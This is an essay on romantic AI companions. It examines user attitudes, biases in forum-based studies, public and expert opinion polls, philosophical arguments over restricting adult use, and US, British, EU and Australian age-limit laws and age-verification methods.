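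Some people apply the idea of consent to their AI companions. A member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI loved a companion but did not want to "force" a relationship on her. Six of the people interviewed by Pang and colleagues had deleted the instructions that shaped their partner's personality. One of them said that even giving their partner a prompt had come to feel like bullying him. The company's training still shapes the model after the instructions are deleted, but deleting them suggests that these users wanted a partner whose personality they didn't dictate.

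### Whether the AI is conscious

r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a forum for people with AI partners, bans discussion of AI consciousness. Its moderators say such talk "tends to derail what the community is about". The ban lets people who disagree about whether AI is conscious share a forum, but it also means researchers can't use the forum's posts to find out how many members think their partner is conscious.

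Interviews show that users disagree about whether companion AI is only a machine. One participant told Lee and colleagues that there were "two camps of people", those who think the AI only reflects what people put into it and those who suspect there is a little more. Another said that Reddit users often tell people who raise the second possibility that they are mentally ill. One interviewee, a practicing family therapist, loved her companion but believed that he didn't love her back, and saw no problem with that.

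Others hold both views at different moments. One of Zhang and Xie's interviewees knew that an algorithm had produced the AI's words but was still moved to tears by them. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, four of the 16 participants made statements suggesting that their companion might one day go beyond the digital world, perhaps to meet them in the afterlife. The sample is too small to show much about how common this belief is, but the statements complicate Manoli and colleagues' account of attachment without belief.

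### What surveys would miss

Ethnographers spend time among a group's members, watching what they do and asking what it means to them. Most of these interview studies are less thorough, but Pang and colleagues combined 62 hours of interviews with extensive observation of the community.

If a survey had asked the 30 participants whether they were in a romantic relationship with an AI, nearly all would presumably have said yes, including two women who saw their relationships very differently. One compared her AI to a host she might hire at a bar, and called it a tool and a "garbage can". The other wanted her partner to understand the weight of every promise, and felt a responsibility toward him in return.

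Interviews can also trace how a person's view changes, while a single survey records it only once. A woman interviewed by Zhang and Xie thought of ChatGPT first as an acquaintance, then as a friend, then as a lover, and "downgraded" it to a friend again after a technical failure. A series of polls could have recorded these changes, but not the reasons for them, which her account explains.

Interviews can't establish how common anything is. Eight interviewees accepted having both human and AI partners, but that 27% can't be generalized to everyone with an AI partner, because the interviewees were a small group of enthusiastic posters and not all of them gave a clear view.

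### Who is missing from the evidence

The MIT researchers could collect only the top-ranked posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, which are the ones members liked most. In those posts, 25% described a clear overall benefit from the relationship and 3% a clear overall harm. Posts about harm may be less popular in a group of people who have AI boyfriends, so the sample may underrepresent them. Suppose a forum has 1,000 happy posts and 200 unhappy ones, and 30% of the happy posts but only 10% of the unhappy ones reach the top list. The list would then contain 300 happy posts and 20 unhappy ones, a ratio of 15 to 1 instead of 5 to 1. Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting the newest posts as well as the most popular.

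People who post also differ from those who only read. r/MyBoyfriendIsAI had more than 27,000 members at the time of the MIT study, so even if each of the 1,506 posts came from a different member, the posters would make up less than 6% of the membership. The direction of this bias depends on the forum. People who visit a product's forum to report a fault make the relationships look more troubled than they are, while people who post wedding pictures in a support group make them look happier. Contented people who don't want help or an audience are missing from both.

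People who have quit AI relationships are the hardest to find, since they have little reason to stay in a forum about a partner they no longer have. If the same number of people start an AI romance every month, and half the relationships last one month and half last twelve, then at any given time there will be twelve people in the long relationships for each person in a short one. Someone who surveyed the forum on any one day would conclude that 92% of AI romances last a year, when only half do.

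*The Arc of Artificial Romance* avoided part of this problem by recruiting people whose relationships had ended as well as people still in one. Six of its 16 participants had ended theirs, four of them after three months or less. All ten continuing relationships had lasted longer than that, so a study limited to current relationships would have missed the short ones.

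## How elite views differ from public ones, and what disapproval can justify

Most of the company leaders, lawmakers and child-safety groups who have spoken publicly about romantic chatbots want to keep children away from them. They disagree about adults, and OpenAI has changed its position twice.

In October 2025, OpenAI reversed its rule against erotica and promised to allow it for verified adults. Sam Altman defended the decision against a wave of criticism (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, 2025). He presented erotica as one example of giving adults more freedom, and said the company would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers (Fortune, 2025).

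OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's erotica feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that advisers warned of unhealthy attachments, and that one feared a "sexy suicide coach". Some employees doubted that the feature served the company's mission, and some investors thought it would earn too little to justify the damage to OpenAI's reputation. The company's age-prediction system also misjudged about one user in ten. OpenAI said it would first do long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachments. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content. OpenAI therefore accepts erotica for adults in principle but doesn't offer it,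 and none of the reported objections was that erotica is wrong in itself.

Microsoft has refused from the start to build sexual chatbots. "That's just not a service we're going to provide," its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, told a conference in October 2025 (Fortune, 2025). He called such chatbots potentially "very dangerous", but he expected other companies to build them and did not call for a ban in those remarks. He does not object to intimacy in general. Windows Central's *AI boss Mustafa Suleyman says "we will never build a sex robot"* notes that he looks forward to AI companions that act as lasting friends. Elon Musk's xAI, by contrast, added a flirtatious anime girlfriend to its chatbot Grok.

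The companies' stated rules are stricter for teenagers. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. Elgan (2026) reports in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that the teen version of ChatGPT, released in August 2026, isn't allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan considers this an admission that OpenAI knows how to make its chatbot less harmful but chooses not to for adults. That doesn't follow, because a company can sincerely think a feature suits adults and not 14-year-olds, as most people think about alcohol. Written rules don't guarantee how the product behaves, though. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that Common Sense Media tested the teen version in October and found that its protections weren't working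 as promised.

Common Sense Media is one of the groups pressing hardest for restrictions on minors, but it doesn't want to close the products to everyone. Its research director, Supreet Mann, said in an interview for Vilcarino's *'Not Meant for Children'* (2026) that companies could offer services such as pornography, gambling and AI as long as young people were not on them. The American Psychological Association directed its concern at the industry. In early 2025 it urged the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, to investigate harms from relationship chatbots, as MacKenzie noted.

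The Senate Judiciary Committee backed the GUARD Act by 22 votes to 0 in spring 2026 (Townhall, 2026). The bill would ban minors from using AI companions and make every chatbot verify its users' ages, according to The Fulcrum's *Senate Committee advances bill banning AI companions for children* (2026). Townhall quotes the bill's Republican sponsor, Josh Hawley, who said that chatbots "develop relationships with kids using fake empathy" and that more than 70% of American children used them. His figure probably comes from Robb and Mann's broadly defined 72%, which covered only teenagers. The argument for the bill is about danger to children rather than sexual morality. The first finding in U.S. Congress' *GUARD Act* (2025), as introduced, is that companies are putting chatbots into more and more products that minors use.

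### Experts and the public on the same question

Public statements come from people who chose to make them, often to sell a product or pass a bill. Surveys that ask experts and the public the same question are a better way to compare their views, but they are rare. The best is McClain, Kennedy and colleagues' *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for which Pew surveyed a random sample of 5,410 adults and 1,013 people who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. 57% of the public were highly concerned that AI would lead to less connection between people, compared with 37% of the experts.

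The experts were slightly more concerned than the public about inaccurate information from AI (70% versus 66%) and equally concerned about biased decisions (55% each). But they were far more hopeful overall, with 56% expecting AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

The large number of men among the experts explains only a little of that optimism. Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected a good effect, and 56% did overall, which implies that about 74% of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, about 50% of the experts would have expected one, still nearly three times the public's share.

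"Less connection between people" covers much more than romance, so an expert could have been thinking of automated call centers. The public answered in August 2024, before Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, and concern about companions may have changed since.

People who work on the social effects of technology seem gloomier than the conference speakers. For Polgar and Ferentinos' *AI Companions*, the nonprofit All Tech Is Human surveyed its community of researchers, engineers, designers and others about AI companions. Of the 108 who replied, 45% expected a net negative effect on society within ten years, 14% a net positive one and 32% a mixed one. Only one in five thought AI companions could reduce loneliness. The organization calls the survey non-scientific, and people who join a group about responsible technology are probably more worried than their colleagues. Still, reports of "expert opinion"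 on AI companions should specify which experts were asked. Even among Pew's AI experts, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

### What the public wants lawmakers to do

In the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 61% of voters called it unacceptable to offer romantic chatbots, and 82% would bar under-16s. More voters worried that government would regulate chatbots too little (58%) than too much (24%). If a chatbot encouraged someone to harm themselves or others and harm followed, 86% wanted the company held accountable.

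Party makes little difference to these views. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin* reports on a September 2025 YouGov poll of 2,000 adults, with separate results for Trump and Harris voters.

| Proposal | All | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit companies from deploying chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors | about 90% | 96% | 93% |
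| Let families sue if a product contributed to harms such as suicide or addiction in their child | 90% | 88% | 95% |
| Give AI companies a legal duty to act in users' best interests | 90% | 92% | 93% |
| Have Congress put protecting children ahead of blocking state AI laws | 90% | 89% | 95% |

Both sponsors campaign for restrictions, and the wording of the second poll favored their position. The question about priorities offered a choice between protecting children from "addiction, sexual exploitation, and suicide" and sparing technology companies a burden. At most four of the 2,000 respondents gave no opinion on any given question, compared with between 6% and 18% on the chatbot questions in the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation. People with no settled view probably chose the option that sounded better for children.

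Pew Research Center's *Nearly 6 in 10 Americans support a social media ban* (2026) gives an idea of how much this matters, because Pew doesn't campaign on the issue. It found that 56% of 9,750 adults supported banning under-16s from social media, 21% opposed it and 23% weren't sure. Leaving out the unsure raises support to 73%. Social media is more familiar than companion AI, and a ban would take it from far more teenagers, so part of the gap from 90% reflects a real difference in opinion. But a plain question with a visible "not sure" option tends to produce smaller majorities.

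The Institute for Family Studies' own later survey did too. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) surveyed about 6,200 people, nationally and in six states, using questions intended to be neutral. Nationally, 63% of registered voters opposed children having AI friends or companions, though fewer than half of all voters opposed it without exception. Another 30% thought it was all right if the AI didn't replace human friends. Opposition was lower than the earlier 90% partly because this question was about companionship, not sex.

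About 80% still wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harms to children. When Toscano and Stone described specific cases, 70% supported major fines or penalties for a company whose AI had convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 43% supported them even for a company whose AI had given a student incorrect study help. The 43% figure suggests that some of the support for penalties comes from dislike of the companies.

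National Parents Union's *NPU Poll* (2026) found similar demand, with eight in ten of 1,511 public-school parents wanting Congress to pass meaningful protections for children. The group used the result to attack a bill that it says would weaken state laws. Support is lower for age verification, which an age limit would need. Vilcarino reports that just over half of adults in a Common Sense Media survey wanted it for AI services.

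So the public and the Senate committee agree on children. Voters and some of their leaders disagree more over whether states should regulate AI at all. Republican leaders in Congress tried twice in 2025 to block states from doing so, and President Trump then ordered officials to draft a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Toscano and Stone found that 62% of voters wanted states to be free to regulate AI in businesses and homes.

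### Other people's children and other people's parents

In the Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project's worldwide surveys, 87% of respondents feared that children would become emotionally dependent on AI, and 73% supported actively discouraging attachment. But only 12.6% said the risks of using AI to help a lonely older person generally outweighed the benefits, and nearly a third said that depended on the individual.

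The contrast is real but smaller than the gap between these figures, because the questions differ. Someone can fear that a child will grow dependent on a chatbot and still think the chatbot worth having. In the same surveys, 81% called AI a valuable educational tool for children. If the same people answered both questions, at least 68% saw both the danger and the value. The question about older people also described someone in need of help, which invites sympathy. Each figure could also be off by around five points because the weighted samples are imprecise.

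Parents were more likely than other people to use AI companions themselves (54.5% versus 42.2%), and less strict about children using them. This fits the general finding that people with more experience of AI accept more of its uses, though the Collective Intelligence Project calls it a paradox. Parents and non-parents also differ in age, which could account for some of the gap.

The 73% wanted schools and parents to do the discouraging. A person can hold that view and see no need for a law, just as many parents limit their children's video games but don't want the police to do it.

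### The three groups side by side

| Question | Lay norms | Online norms | Elite norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI romance acceptable for adults? | 61% of US voters call it unacceptable for companies to offer (Americans for Responsible Innovation); 17% worldwide accept AI romantic partners (Collective Intelligence Project) | Forums for people with AI partners accept it; no survey of wider online opinion | No survey; Microsoft refuses to offer erotica, while OpenAI accepts it in principle but doesn't offer it |
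| Should minors have access to romantic chatbots? | 82% of US voters would bar under-16s (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | r/MyBoyfriendIsAI admits only adults; no comparable data on the law | No survey; a Senate committee voted 22–0 to ban AI companions for minors (Townhall) |
| Will AI weaken connection between people? | 57% of US adults highly concerned (McClain and colleagues) | No comparable data | 37% of AI experts highly concerned (McClain and colleagues) |
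| Do the risks of AI outweigh the benefits for lonely older people? | 12.6% worldwide say they generally do (Collective Intelligence Project) | No comparable data | No comparable data |
| Is too little regulation a bigger worry than too much? | Yes, by 58% to 24% of US voters on chatbots (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | No comparable data | Yes, among AI experts, on AI in general (McClain and colleagues) |

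Only the question about human connection has directly comparable figures for two of the groups. The online column is mostly empty because nobody has asked members of these communities the pollsters' questions. They don't necessarily oppose all regulation. One thread on OpenAI's user forum contained a demand for an "age-verified adult mode", so at least some people who want erotica from ChatGPT would accept an age check, though we can't tell from a single thread how many would.

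### From disapproval to a law

Polls like these often serve as an argument for legislation. The Institute for Family Studies called its results "a mandate". Applied to adults, the argument needs several steps:

1. Most people disapprove of AI romance.
2. Their disapproval is a moral judgment and not just distaste.
3. The law may restrict what most people judge to be morally wrong.
4. Restricting AI romance would do more good than harm.

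If all four are true, the law should restrict it. The first is true in a loose sense, but the polls measured disapproval of companies that offer romantic chatbots, or people's unwillingness to have an AI partner themselves. Neither amounts to wanting to restrict other adults. The nearest evidence comes from the Meta and Stanford forum. After discussion, a bare majority of the Germans opposed letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots, and no other group had a majority against it. The question didn't specify whether the law or the companies would forbid these relationships.

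The second step is weaker. In the study by Eriksson and colleagues, far more people called AI romance unnatural than risky. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1966 that a moral position has to rest on reasons a person would apply consistently. Prejudice, disgust, a false belief or an opinion copied from other people doesn't qualify, however many people share it. Some objections to AI romance pass this test, such as the belief that love requires two beings who can care about each other and that companies wrong people by selling them an imitation. "It's unnatural" doesn't pass on its own, because people who say it probably accept other unnatural things, such as contact lenses. The polls can't show how many of the 61% have a reason that passes.

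The third step has long been disputed. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. Neither the adult's own good nor other people's offense at how they live is a sufficient reason. Mill did allow people to argue with or avoid someone whose way of life they disapproved of, so by this reasoning a neighbor may tell Ayrin that Leo is a waste of her life but may not ask the state to take Leo away.

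Mill's principle allows laws when somebody else suffers. Ayrin's husband had a claim on her attention, and a child whose father spends every evening with a chatbot has a stronger one. But Mill thought that the law should punish the neglect, not the habit behind it. A father who neglects his children because he drinks should be punished for the neglect, just as a sober father should be for the same neglect. Where affairs with people are legal, it would also be hard to justify punishing an affair with a chatbot for the sake of the betrayed spouse.

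A century later the British judge Patrick Devlin rejected the principle. In 1957 an official committee under John Wolfenden had recommended that Britain stop prosecuting men for private, consensual sex with other men, because private morality was not the law's business. Devlin replied in a 1959 lecture that shared moral beliefs hold a society together, as its government does, so it may defend those beliefs by law as it defends itself against treason. He gave the example of people getting drunk in private every night. He argued that one person doing this does little damage but half the population doing it would harm society, and that lawmakers need not wait for the number to reach a set threshold before acting.

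The best philosophical argument for restricting AI romance among adults is that its widespread use could harm people who don't take part. One lonely man who prefers a chatbot to dating has little effect on anyone else, but if a third of young adults did the same, those who still wanted a human partner would have fewer people to meet, and there would be fewer marriages and children. The 57% of Americans who were highly concerned about human connection may have had something like this in mind.

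Devlin, however, held that a majority's dislike of a practice was not nearly enough to justify using the law against it. There had to be "a real feeling of reprobation" among ordinary reasonable people. He also wanted the law to tolerate as much individual freedom as the integrity of society allowed. In the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 43% strongly disagreed that it was acceptable for companies to offer romantic chatbots. That could count as reprobation toward the companies, but it falls short of a majority and isn't about the users.

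The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered Devlin in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963). He pointed out that Devlin had offered no evidence that societies fall apart when their sexual morality changes. If a society is defined as its current moral beliefs, then any change in those beliefs destroys it, but only by definition. Hart also argued that if the law protected people from the distress of learning about behavior they think is wrong, the only freedom left would be to do what nobody seriously minded.

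England and Wales decriminalized sex between men in 1967 despite widespread disapproval, and society didn't collapse, as Devlin's argument suggested it might. That is a good reason not to let disapproval alone settle the matter, but it is a poor guide to whether AI romance is harmless. Two men in love can look after each other, whereas an AI partner belongs to a company that may profit from keeping the user attached. Hart's demand for evidence applies here too, and so far there is little evidence of social damage. About 1% of American adults report ever having had an AI romance, and the studies that link heavy use to less stable relationships can't show which came first.

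### Protecting people from themselves

A lawmaker can skip the third step and argue that AI romance should be restricted for the good of the people who have it. This is paternalism, and philosophers distinguish a soft version from a hard one. Soft paternalism permits interference only when a choice isn't properly informed or voluntary, and Mill accepted this much. If a man is about to step onto a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Hard paternalism would permit holding him back even if he knew the risk and wanted to cross.

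Mill excluded children from his principle because they can't yet judge their own interests, so a supporter of *On Liberty* can consistently vote for an age limit. The 82% who would bar under-16s therefore have a stronger case than the 61% would have if they wanted a ban for everyone. Their case is stronger because there is a reason to restrict children's choices that doesn't depend on anyone's disapproval, not because their majority is larger.

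Soft paternalism would justify telling adults things they may not know, such as that a company can withdraw the model behind their companion. It could justify more intervention for people who are emotionally dependent, since someone who has tried to cut down and failed isn't choosing freely in the ordinary sense. Hart thought Mill imagined adults as more settled in their desires, and less open to outside influence, than they are. A product that its maker has tuned to be agreeable is a good example of such influence.

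This argument doesn't justify banning companion AI for everyone. Most people accept seat-belt laws because a belt barely inconveniences the driver and may save their life. Someone who regards a chatbot as their partner would lose a great deal under a ban, and the benefit is uncertain. Kirk and colleagues' experiment found no discernible benefit from the chatbots, which is a reason to doubt the advertising but not enough to justify a prohibition, since the same standard would require banning most television.

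The same reasoning raises a problem for the public's relaxed view of older people using companion AI. A soft paternalist cares whether a person can understand the choice and walk away from it, and age is only a rough sign of that. An 80-year-old with dementia may be less able than a 15-year-old to remember that the voice belongs to a machine. Perhaps the people who saw little risk were picturing a healthy widow who misses conversation. They may also be sympathetic because they believe older people have fewer alternatives, which is a reason to offer them company but doesn't make them less vulnerable.

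### What majorities may do to markets

Someone who believes in majority rule may find all this irrelevant, because voters constantly regulate trade without strict proof of harm. In 1998 about 60% of Californian voters backed a measure that made it a crime to sell horsemeat for people to eat. Horsemeat is no more dangerous than beef, and people in other countries eat it. The economist Alvin Roth used the measure in 2007 as an example of how repugnance alone can close a market. If 60% of voters can ban the sale of horsemeat, it isn't obvious why 61% shouldn't be allowed to ban the sale of AI girlfriends.

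This reply is strong against anyone who thinks companies have a natural right to sell whatever people will buy. It also matches what the public was asked, since the 61% were judging companies. Hart answered that giving power to the majority is the best way to govern, but that this doesn't make everything the majority does right. A majority can have the authority to pass a law that treats a minority badly. Californians who liked horsemeat could eat something else, but a person attached to an AI companion can't replace it so easily, and the voters who would take it away would lose nothing themselves. A poll also differs from a vote, because people answer it in seconds without hearing the other side.

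The democratic reply is much stronger for some rules than for others, as Ayrin's case illustrates. A ban on use would make her relationship with Leo an offense and require the state to look into private conversations, and nobody in the polls or statements described here asked for it. A ban on sales would not make her an offender, but it would forbid OpenAI to provide Leo, so she would lose him unless she learned to run a freely available model on her own computer. A duty on sellers would let her keep Leo while limiting what OpenAI could do to her through him, such as adjusting his replies to keep her online longer.

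Mill distinguished between people who indulge in a vice and those who profit from encouraging it. He thought society had to tolerate gambling, but he was unsure whether it had to tolerate the keeper of a gambling house. He called alcohol sellers' interest in promoting drunkenness "a real evil" that justified restrictions which would otherwise violate liberty. A company that earns more the longer people use its companion app is in much the same position, so even a strict defender of private freedom has a reason to regulate it.

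Public opinion points the same way. In the Global Dialogues, 55% trusted AI chatbots but only 34% trusted the companies that make them. The 90% who wanted AI companies to act in their users' best interests were answering a question that compared those companies to doctors and lawyers. A doctor's duty forbids profiting at patients' expense, but it leaves patients free to refuse treatment and make other choices the doctor thinks foolish.

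A duty can still have the effect of a ban if it is burdensome enough. A company that risks a large judgment whenever a user comes to harm may decide, as OpenAI's investors did about erotica, that romance isn't worth the risk. Its customers would then go to the smaller, less scrutinized companies that already sell sexual chatbots, some of which would have less money to pay a judgment and less of a reputation to lose.

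## Age limits and age checks

Most American voters want to keep children away from romantic chatbots, and most lawmakers who have spoken about the issue agree. But to write a statute, lawmakers have to settle details that pollsters rarely ask about: which products it covers, what the age limit is, whether it bars the whole product or only some features, how companies must find out who is underage, and who is punished when a child gets access anyway.

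| Rule | Products | Who it protects | What it bars | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, S9051B | Chatbots that give "ongoing, adaptive responses", with narrow exemptions | Under-18s, and anyone whose age the company hasn't checked | Twelve features | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| California, SB 1119 | Chatbots able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Minors, or everyone if the company doesn't establish ages | Some features; also requires safety defaults and audits | Most duties start July 1, 2027 |
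| Connecticut | Bots that simulate human conversation | Minors | Any bot foreseeably capable of listed harms | Starts in 2027 |
| GUARD Act (US Senate) | AI companions | Minors | The whole product | Passed by committee, April 2026 |
| British government plan | "Romantic companion" chatbots, and intimate features of other chatbots | Under-18s | The whole product for the first, the features for the second | Expected in spring 2027 |

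Most of the twelve state laws that Tobey and colleagues compared in September do not bar children from using the products. Ten of the twelve give companies extra duties toward minors, generally to take "reasonable measures" against sexually explicit material and emotional manipulation, and to offer parental controls. In most states these duties apply only when a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor, so companies have little incentive to ask users their age. Colorado and Georgia require companies to make a "commercially reasonable" effort to estimate ages, though Georgia's duty depends on how likely a child is to reach sexual features. Rhode Island and New York had no special rules for minors, but New York has since passed a much stricter law.

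### New York's twelve features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on October 28, 2026, and promised that minors would lose access to chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends", according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), prohibits companies from giving anyone under 18 a chatbot that does any of the following:

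- suggests that it is human, alive or able to feel, or that it is a human character, real or fictional
- implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- offers personal opinions or makes emotional appeals, even if the user asks for them
- flatters the user
- brings up the user's emotions unprompted
- uses personal or health information that the user gave it more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session
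- deceives minors about being a machine
- simulates companionship in some other way that the attorney general has prohibited by regulation
- promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse
- encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding professional help
- puts keeping the user engaged ahead of its own safety rules
- produces sexually explicit material

The law applies to any generative AI that holds a continuing conversation, not just companion apps. It exempts bots for customer service and for research or technical help only if they can't discuss anything else. ChatGPT can discuss almost anything, so it seems to be covered, though Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) found no ruling or regulation that settles the point. This broad scope avoids covering Replika but missing Leo. Companies have an interest in narrower definitions,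 and McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported for NPR that technology firms were trying to get some of their key products exempted from state rules.

The list is broad enough to catch harmless conversation too. A chatbot could compare two essay openings for a 16-year-old, but perhaps could not say "I prefer the second". The law also seems to ban a history exercise in which pupils question a simulated Abraham Lincoln, unless the bot can do nothing else. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, said it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can write regulations that define this boundary, but the ban starts on January 1 even without them.

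The rule on memory could make a child less safe. If a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she wants to die, and on Tuesday asks how many pills are in a packet, the chatbot has to remember the first message to recognize the danger in the second. On a plain reading, New York forbids it to use that memory. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require special procedures for users who show repeated signs of crisis. Those signs are hard to detect across several days if the chatbot can't remember earlier conversations.

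Under the ban, a company may offer the twelve features only if the user is not a "covered minor" and the company has used an approved method to establish this. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), a memo from a New York business group about an earlier draft, objected that these conditions conflict, because a "covered minor" is someone the company actually knows to be under 18, yet the company must check everybody. The final law kept both conditions, which can work together. A company that checks nobody breaks the law even if it knows nothing about its users' ages, but one that checks properly and mistakes a 17-year-old for an adult probably doesn't, because it doesn't actually know the user is a minor.

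Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation. If each child counted as one, a company that gave 1,000 minors a flattering chatbot without checking their ages could face up to $25 million in penalties. If each reply counted, the maximum would be far higher. Families can't sue under the act, though they may still bring other kinds of claims, as Megan Garcia did.

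### California and Connecticut

California's SB 1119, signed on September 10, requires companies to either establish each user's age or treat every user as a minor, as the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*. The law covers chatbots that are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and of sustaining a relationship, so it probably also applies to some general-purpose chatbots.

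A company that lets children use its chatbot must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed version, publish a child safety policy, submit to independent audits and turn off lasting memory by default. If a child seems about to attempt suicide, it must either alert a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. A company that keeps children out has to do almost none of this, but it must check ages and publish how it does so. A law written to make chatbots safer for children may therefore lead companies to exclude them, especially small companies that can't afford the audits.

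A homework helper could treat every user as a minor and its adult customers would hardly notice, but the same policy would ruin a company that sells AI girlfriends.

Connecticut's law depends on what the product can do, whereas most states' laws depend on the company's effort. According to Tobey and colleagues, it forbids offering a companion bot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, including some kinds of mental health service. Suppose a company's filter stops 999 out of 1,000 attempts to start sexual role-play. The company has arguably taken the reasonable measures that other states require, but its bot is still capable of sexual role-play, and the company can foresee about a thousand successes in a million attempts. If courts take "capable of" literally, hardly any chatbot based on a language model could be offered to a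 minor in Connecticut. They may well choose a milder reading, since the law also contains the word "reasonably".

### Congress

The GUARD Act is the federal bill closest to a full ban. It would bar minors from AI companions and require every chatbot to verify its users' ages. Companies would also face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

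Other senators prefer to limit features. A bill from Senators Kim and Husted would prohibit romantic interactions with children and require parental safeguards (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). Senator Curtis, who sponsored another bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, worries about children relying on chatbots for emotional support (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026).

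The House took a different approach on June 29, when it passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the bill would make chatbots disclose that they are AI and require age checks for pornography, but does not mention barring minors from companions. In August a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own, which Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* expected to clash with the House package. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by late October, when New York acted, so the states were setting the rules.

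### Britain, the European Union and Australia

The British government announced in June 2026 that chatbots designed for sexual relationships or role-play would have to enforce a minimum age of 18, and that other chatbots would have to restrict similar features for under-18s (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move*, 2026). It also set a minimum age of 16 for social media. The first regulations are due before the end of 2026 and should take effect in spring 2027.

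Teenagers would keep ChatGPT without the explicit features. They are a large group of users. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that children were more likely than adults to use chatbots, and that some in both groups turned to them for companionship. The law firm CMS reports a criticism that the plan may miss general companion apps, where people can become dependent on a chatbot or intimate with a character they invented, even though the product has no sexual purpose. Character.AI is one app that fits this description.

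Britain's Online Safety Act has a related gap. It doesn't cover chatbots that neither search the internet nor let users share content with each other. On December 8 the government opened a consultation on closing this gap, announced in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The proposals concern illegal content, such as encouragement of suicide, not age limits.

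In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions, though younger children could use them with their parents' consent. Australia's ban on social media for under-16s covers platforms where people interact with one another, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that talks to one person in private. Australia's online safety regulator registered separate industry codes in September 2025 that require AI companion services to keep sexual and self-harm material away from under-18s.

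### Ways to establish age

Age assurance ranges from asking people how old they are to inspecting their passports. The more reliable methods usually reveal more about the person.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The user types a date of birth | Children lie | A date that may be false |
| Device signal | The phone passes on an age bracket entered at setup | False entries and shared phones | An age bracket |
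| Facial estimation | Software guesses age from a selfie | Poor accuracy near the age limit | A picture of a face, unless the phone or another firm handles it |
| Identity document | Software compares a document with a selfie | Borrowed documents, and adults who have none | Name, face and date of birth |
| Behavioral prediction | A model infers age from chats and habits | Adults who write like teenagers, and the reverse | An inferred age, drawn from private conversations |
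| Existing records | The company looks for a credit card or an old account | Children who use a parent's card | Payment or account details |
| Cryptographic proof | Someone who already knows the user's age vouches for it | Mistakes in the original check | Only whether the user is old enough |

New York lets companies accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. This is sensible because a child gains something by pretending to be 18, while an adult has little reason to pretend to be 15. California's proposed regulations also reject self-declaration. For apps, however, California relies on the device signal. Eichen and Leong explain that a company that receives this signal is deemed to know the user's age range. But the signal is only as accurate as the age entered when the device was set up. A parent setting up a child's phone will usually enter the child's real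 age, but a 15-year-old setting up their own may not.

Existing records work better for checking age on old services than on new ones. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) says British adults may not need a new age check for social media if their account is more than 16 years old. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so no ChatGPT account will be that old before late 2038.

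Facial estimation has the best published error figures. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs and found that the average error on visa photographs had fallen over a decade to about three years. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's. Newer programs may be more accurate, but errors will be larger on selfies taken in dark rooms.

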